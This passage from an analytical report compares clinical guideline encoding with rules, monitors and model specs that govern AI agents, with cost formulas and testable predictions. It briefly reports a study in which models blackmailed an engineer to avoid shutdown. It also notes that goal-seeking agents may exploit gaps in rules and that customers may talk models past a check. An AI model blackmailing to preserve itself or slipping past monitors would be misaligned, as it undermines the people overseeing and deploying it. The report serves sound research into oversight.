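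OpenAI gave a similar reason for revising its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models are taking more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions and values and use sound judgement in cases that their instructions don't cover. They must still act on what people want and accept human oversight. OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

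The revised Spec also describes a danger in relying on judgement, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases nobody anticipated, but one that privately decides what someone "really" wants takes the choice away from that person. If a user is about to send an angry email, for instance, the model can suggest that they might regret it, but should not act as if they had already changed their mind. Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec is similar to the old one in practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so help little with hard cases.

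Some evidence suggests that training on reasons works. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models in several ways and tested them on fictional dilemmas, including some in which an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. According to Clauday's summary, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on examples of good behaviour reduced the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 percent. When the same examples also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3 percent.

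Another set of training examples was less like the test because the user faced the ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice. Three million tokens (pieces of words) of this material worked as well as 85 million tokens of material that closely resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues also report that training on scenarios like those in the test had brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate near zero, but that it still misbehaved more often than later models in very different situations. Its good score on familiar cases didn't reveal this problem, much as a perfect conformance score can fail to reveal a bad encoding.

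These results don't show that an institution can rely on a model's understanding in general. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This can be true alongside the results above, because some kinds of training may carry over much better than others. A company deploying a model can't tell which principles have carried over to its own tasks without testing them.

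A model with excellent judgement may also lack facts it needs. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out that a model has access only to the current interaction and rarely has information about the user's full situation or what other safeguards exist. For example, a shop may require approval for refunds above $200 because of a contract with its insurer. A model without access to the contract can't infer that limit from fairness to customers.

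Hart's second reason also applies to models. If an institution has never decided between two aims, a model that chooses between them is making policy, even if its choice is sensible. OpenAI accepts that intelligence alone doesn't settle such trade-offs, and argues that ambiguity does more harm as models grow more capable and act more independently. Better judgement in models is therefore a reason to keep writing down a policy's aims and to explain them more clearly.

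### The cost of a rule and the cost of a judgement

Economists have studied the same choice in law. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares precise rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, with standards, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. A rule takes more work to write because someone has to settle its content in advance, while a standard takes more work to apply because someone has to interpret it in each case. Rules therefore suit common, similar situations, and standards suit rare or varied ones.

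Let *F* be the extra cost of writing and validating a rule, *n* the number of cases, *s* the cost of judging one case under a standard, and *r* the cost of applying the rule to one case. The rule is cheaper overall if:

```
F < n × (s − r)
```

Suppose the shop wants to handle refunds for damaged goods. Writing and validating a rule would cost $2,000, and running it would cost almost nothing. Having an employee judge each request costs $4 per refund, so the rule would pay for itself after 500 refunds. If a language model drafts the rule and the shop pays only $1,500 for validation, the break-even point falls to 375 refunds. But if the alternative is a language model that judges each request for 2 cents, even the $1,500 rule would need 75,000 refunds to pay for itself.

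The same technology that made rules cheaper to encode has also made case-by-case judgement cheaper, so low encoding costs alone don't justify encoding more. At these prices, mistakes matter more than running costs. If the model wrongly pays one more $100 refund per 1,000 cases than the rule would, its mistakes add 10 cents per case, and the rule pays for itself after 12,500 cases.

The calculation leaves out some benefits of rules. Customers can know a precise rule in advance, and an auditor can check it. It also leaves out a drawback, which is that whoever writes the rule must settle questions that policy writers may have left vague on purpose.

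### A small core

Supporters of the first two positions end up close to the third. Zheng and colleagues, who want a program to check every step, leave passages that need judgement outside the hard constraints. OpenAI, which wants models to understand values, has a few hard rules, mostly prohibitions, that users and developers can't override, and a larger set of defaults. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the October revision kept this arrangement, with firm limits only where people need protection.

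The two cores work differently, however. Even a hard rule in the Model Spec is prose that a model learns through training and has to interpret. OpenAI describes the Spec as one of several layers, alongside monitoring and policy enforcement in its products. In the design by Zheng and colleagues, a separate program applies the hard rules. An institution that adopts a small core must therefore decide which clauses to include and how to enforce each one.

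Whether a clause belongs in an enforced core depends largely on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *H* be the harm from allowing a forbidden action, *B* the cost of blocking a legitimate one, and *q* the share of matching actions that really are forbidden. Blocking all of them is better than allowing all of them if:

```
q > B / (B + H)
```

For an agent that might send a customer database to an outsider, *H* could be $1,000,000 and *B* $50, the cost of an employee's time to send the file by hand, so blocking is worthwhile even if just one attempt in 20,000 is improper. For a doubtful refund, *H* might be $100 and *B* $20 in lost goodwill, so blocking is worthwhile only if more than a sixth of the matching refunds are improper.

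If a better model rarely proposes an improper refund, *q* falls, and a crude rule about refunds starts to do more harm than good. The rule about the customer database remains worthwhile until improper attempts become extremely rare. The best core should therefore shrink toward the most harmful actions as models improve. An attacker could raise *q* again, so an agent that reads material from strangers needs a larger core than one that reads only internal files.

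The facts that decide a case must also be available. ATHENA's encoders could express the exclusion for cancer pain precisely, but the patient's record didn't show what was causing the pain. Zheng and colleagues note that a check may be essential in intensive care but only advisory at an outpatient visit. Similarly, a clause in an agent's rules may belong in the core for some tasks but not others.

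Of the three positions, encoding only a small core of rules has the most clinical support. The people who wrote the opioid guideline, for example, accepted ATHENA's rules on ending treatment once the team left the timing to clinicians. But those clinicians were trained and were talking to the patient. When a company removes a clause from its monitor, a model decides those cases unless the company sends them to a person. The clinical evidence can help decide which clauses are too uncertain to encode, but it doesn't show whether a model will handle them well.

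### Where agents differ from clinicians

Clinicians can overrule most advice from software, and this has protected patients from many bad rules. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which clinicians overrode about 90 percent of alerts that ignored the patient's circumstances. If only half of those overrides were justified, a hospital that turned the alerts into hard blocks would have stopped 45 legitimate decisions for every 100 alerts. Rules that a monitor enforces on an AI agent therefore have to be more accurate than rules that trigger an alert. But the operator doesn't have to persuade anyone to read the advice, whereas getting clinicians to read it was the main problem in the trial by Eccles and colleagues.

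An operator can restore some of this protection by sending blocked actions to an employee for approval. The employee may then suffer from alert fatigue, as doctors do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also warns that people may approve a harmful request because they don't understand it.

The malfunctions in hospitals were accidents, but an agent working toward a goal may look for a way to reach it that no rule covers. Gaps in the rules are therefore probably more dangerous with AI agents than the clinical record suggests.

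Agents also receive more varied tasks than a clinical guideline covers. Guideline writers know roughly which decisions a clinician will face. Similarly, a phone app usually has a fixed purpose, so its developer can request suitable permissions in advance. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a user can give an agent a new task in ordinary language and change it along the way. Sending a spreadsheet to an outside address might be the purpose of one task and a serious leak in another. A customer service agent has a narrower job, so the clinical lessons fit it better than they fit a general assistant.

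Other differences make the work easier for agent builders. A hospital program in the 1990s couldn't do anything with the word "promptly" until someone replaced it with a number. A language model can apply the word directly, and a formal rule can use its answer:

```
Deny(a) :- Refund(a), not ReportedPromptly(a).
```

The encoder no longer has to invent a deadline. But the monitor's guarantee doesn't cover the model's answer, and a customer might talk the model into accepting a late report.

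An institution can at least measure how well a model interprets such terms. For its tests of the Model Spec, OpenAI wrote sample responses, had people label each one as compliant or not, and compared their labels with those of a model that used a written scoring guide. When the two disagreed, a reviewer decided whether the error was in the guide, the model's interpretation of it or the human label.

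Faster drafting also lets teams start encoding rules before the policy is finished. The ATHENA team needed about 30 meetings to settle its rules, so it had good reason to wait for a finished guideline. A company can now compile a draft policy in minutes, see which cases come out wrong, and rewrite the text the same afternoon. This makes joint authoring, which the CDC had to organise as a 12-phase process, practical for a small team. The policy's owners may still take as long as before to agree.

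Perhaps the largest advantage is control over the data. Guideline writers can't make thousands of hospitals record the cause of a patient's pain, and most hospitals could only adapt the rule to the data they had. A shop that builds its own refund tool can collect the data its rule needs by adding a required field for the refund reason and rejecting any call that leaves it empty.

This control is weaker if the agent fills in the field, because the monitor is then checking only the agent's version of events. A record from the delivery company would be better evidence. Agents that use other companies' websites face much the same problem as hospitals that import rules. Logs can also be incomplete. Lindsey reports growing concern that models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. If so, a log would show what an agent did but not why.

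### Predictions for ambiguity and local adaptation

The predictions below are this report's inferences from experience with executable clinical guidelines and from the differences between clinicians and agents. None of the cited works makes or tests these predictions, and the percentages are rough degrees of belief.

Better models will probably not eliminate ambiguity. If two of the best current models separately encode an ordinary company policy that was not written to be encoded, their versions will, for most such policies, disagree on at least one realistic case (90 percent confidence). When the policy's owners review these disagreements, they will blame the policy's wording more often than the models (70 percent confidence).

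The first figure is high because this lesson depends on language, which medicine and business share. No encoder could tell from the text alone exactly what was meant by "previous radiotherapy" in the study by Dentler and colleagues, or by the airline's confirmation clause in the tests by Yu and colleagues. The second figure is lower because models still make simple translation errors, such as leaving out a qualifier, and these could outnumber the real ambiguities.

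Researchers could test this with 20 policies from real companies and a few hundred cases per policy, including some close to the limits. The first claim would be wrong if the two encodings agreed on every case for most of the policies. The second would be wrong if the policy owners traced most disagreements to translation errors. The owners should also judge a sample of the cases on which the encodings agree, in case both contain the same translation error.

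*Local adaptation* will usually still be necessary when a company imports a shared set of rules, but most of the changes will be to thresholds, tool names and data formats, and the logic will stay the same (confidence: 70 percent). Michel and colleagues found that rules about lead differed greatly between states but depended on only five facts. In Indianapolis, Dixon and colleagues traced the biggest disagreement to a mismatched code.

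Rules for AI agents may need less local adaptation than clinical rules did, mainly because a few software companies might supply the same tools to thousands of businesses. A rule written for a popular refund tool would then run unchanged in every business that used the tool. Hospitals also bought their record systems from a limited number of vendors, and their data still wasn't uniform, but a tool's schema leaves less room for local variation than a patient's record does.

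A fair test would install the same refund rules at, say, ten companies that built their tools separately. Each company would run its own tests, which would have to include refunds that the rules must block. The prediction would fail if most companies passed without editing the rules. It would also fail if most of the edits changed the logic, because this would suggest that companies disagree about policy more than about data.

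### Predictions for maintenance and version drift

The clearest clinical lesson for maintenance is that rules that wrongly stop blocking actions will stay broken longer than rules that wrongly block them (85 percent confidence). The malfunctions that Wright, Hickman and colleagues studied followed this pattern. The cause has little to do with medicine, since customers complain when they are refused a refund but rarely when they get one by mistake.

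This prediction applies to companies that depend on complaints to find faults. A company that blocks by default, or regularly sends its monitor forbidden test calls, could find a silent fault as quickly as a noisy one. Repair records alone would be a poor test of the prediction, because they leave out silent faults that nobody has found. An auditor would have to send test calls to the monitors of several companies and work out from their logs when each fault began. If the silent faults were no older than the noisy ones, that would count against the prediction.

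Over three years, companies will also spend more staff time testing and revising their rules than they spent writing them (65 percent). Tools and models change often, and each change can break a rule or make it unnecessary. For example, OpenAI says its Model Spec once advised models to show their work before answering questions that needed calculations, but newer models learn to do this without the advice. A company could keep such a rule for years because nobody remembers why it was added. Confidence is moderate because models may take over much of the testing and the hospital studies didn't measure staff time. Time records from a dozen companies would settle the question.

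Version drift will occur in different places. A program can recompile the rules whenever the text changes, so mismatches between the text and the rules should become less common. Most of the remaining trouble will come from mismatches between the rules and the tools, or between the text and the model's behaviour (65 percent confidence). Recompiling would not have helped with amiodarone, since the policy hadn't changed, and it doesn't retrain a model. OpenAI usually writes its Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and lists several reasons why models fall short of it. Training may lag behind the text, may teach something inconsistent with it, and can't cover every situation. A model can also behave correctly in training for the wrong reasons.

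Zheng and colleagues propose fixing each institution to a particular version of its encoded guidelines, but they leave drift as an open problem. They also suggest keeping the version in force at the time of each past decision, so that an auditor can reconstruct the decision. This would make drift easier to trace but wouldn't prevent it.

An audit one year after deployment could test the prediction by sorting every mismatch according to which two parts no longer agree. If outdated encodings of the text were the most common kind, the prediction would be wrong. This could easily happen because, although recompiling takes minutes, each new version needs validation, and a busy company might put off the update when nobody has time to check it.
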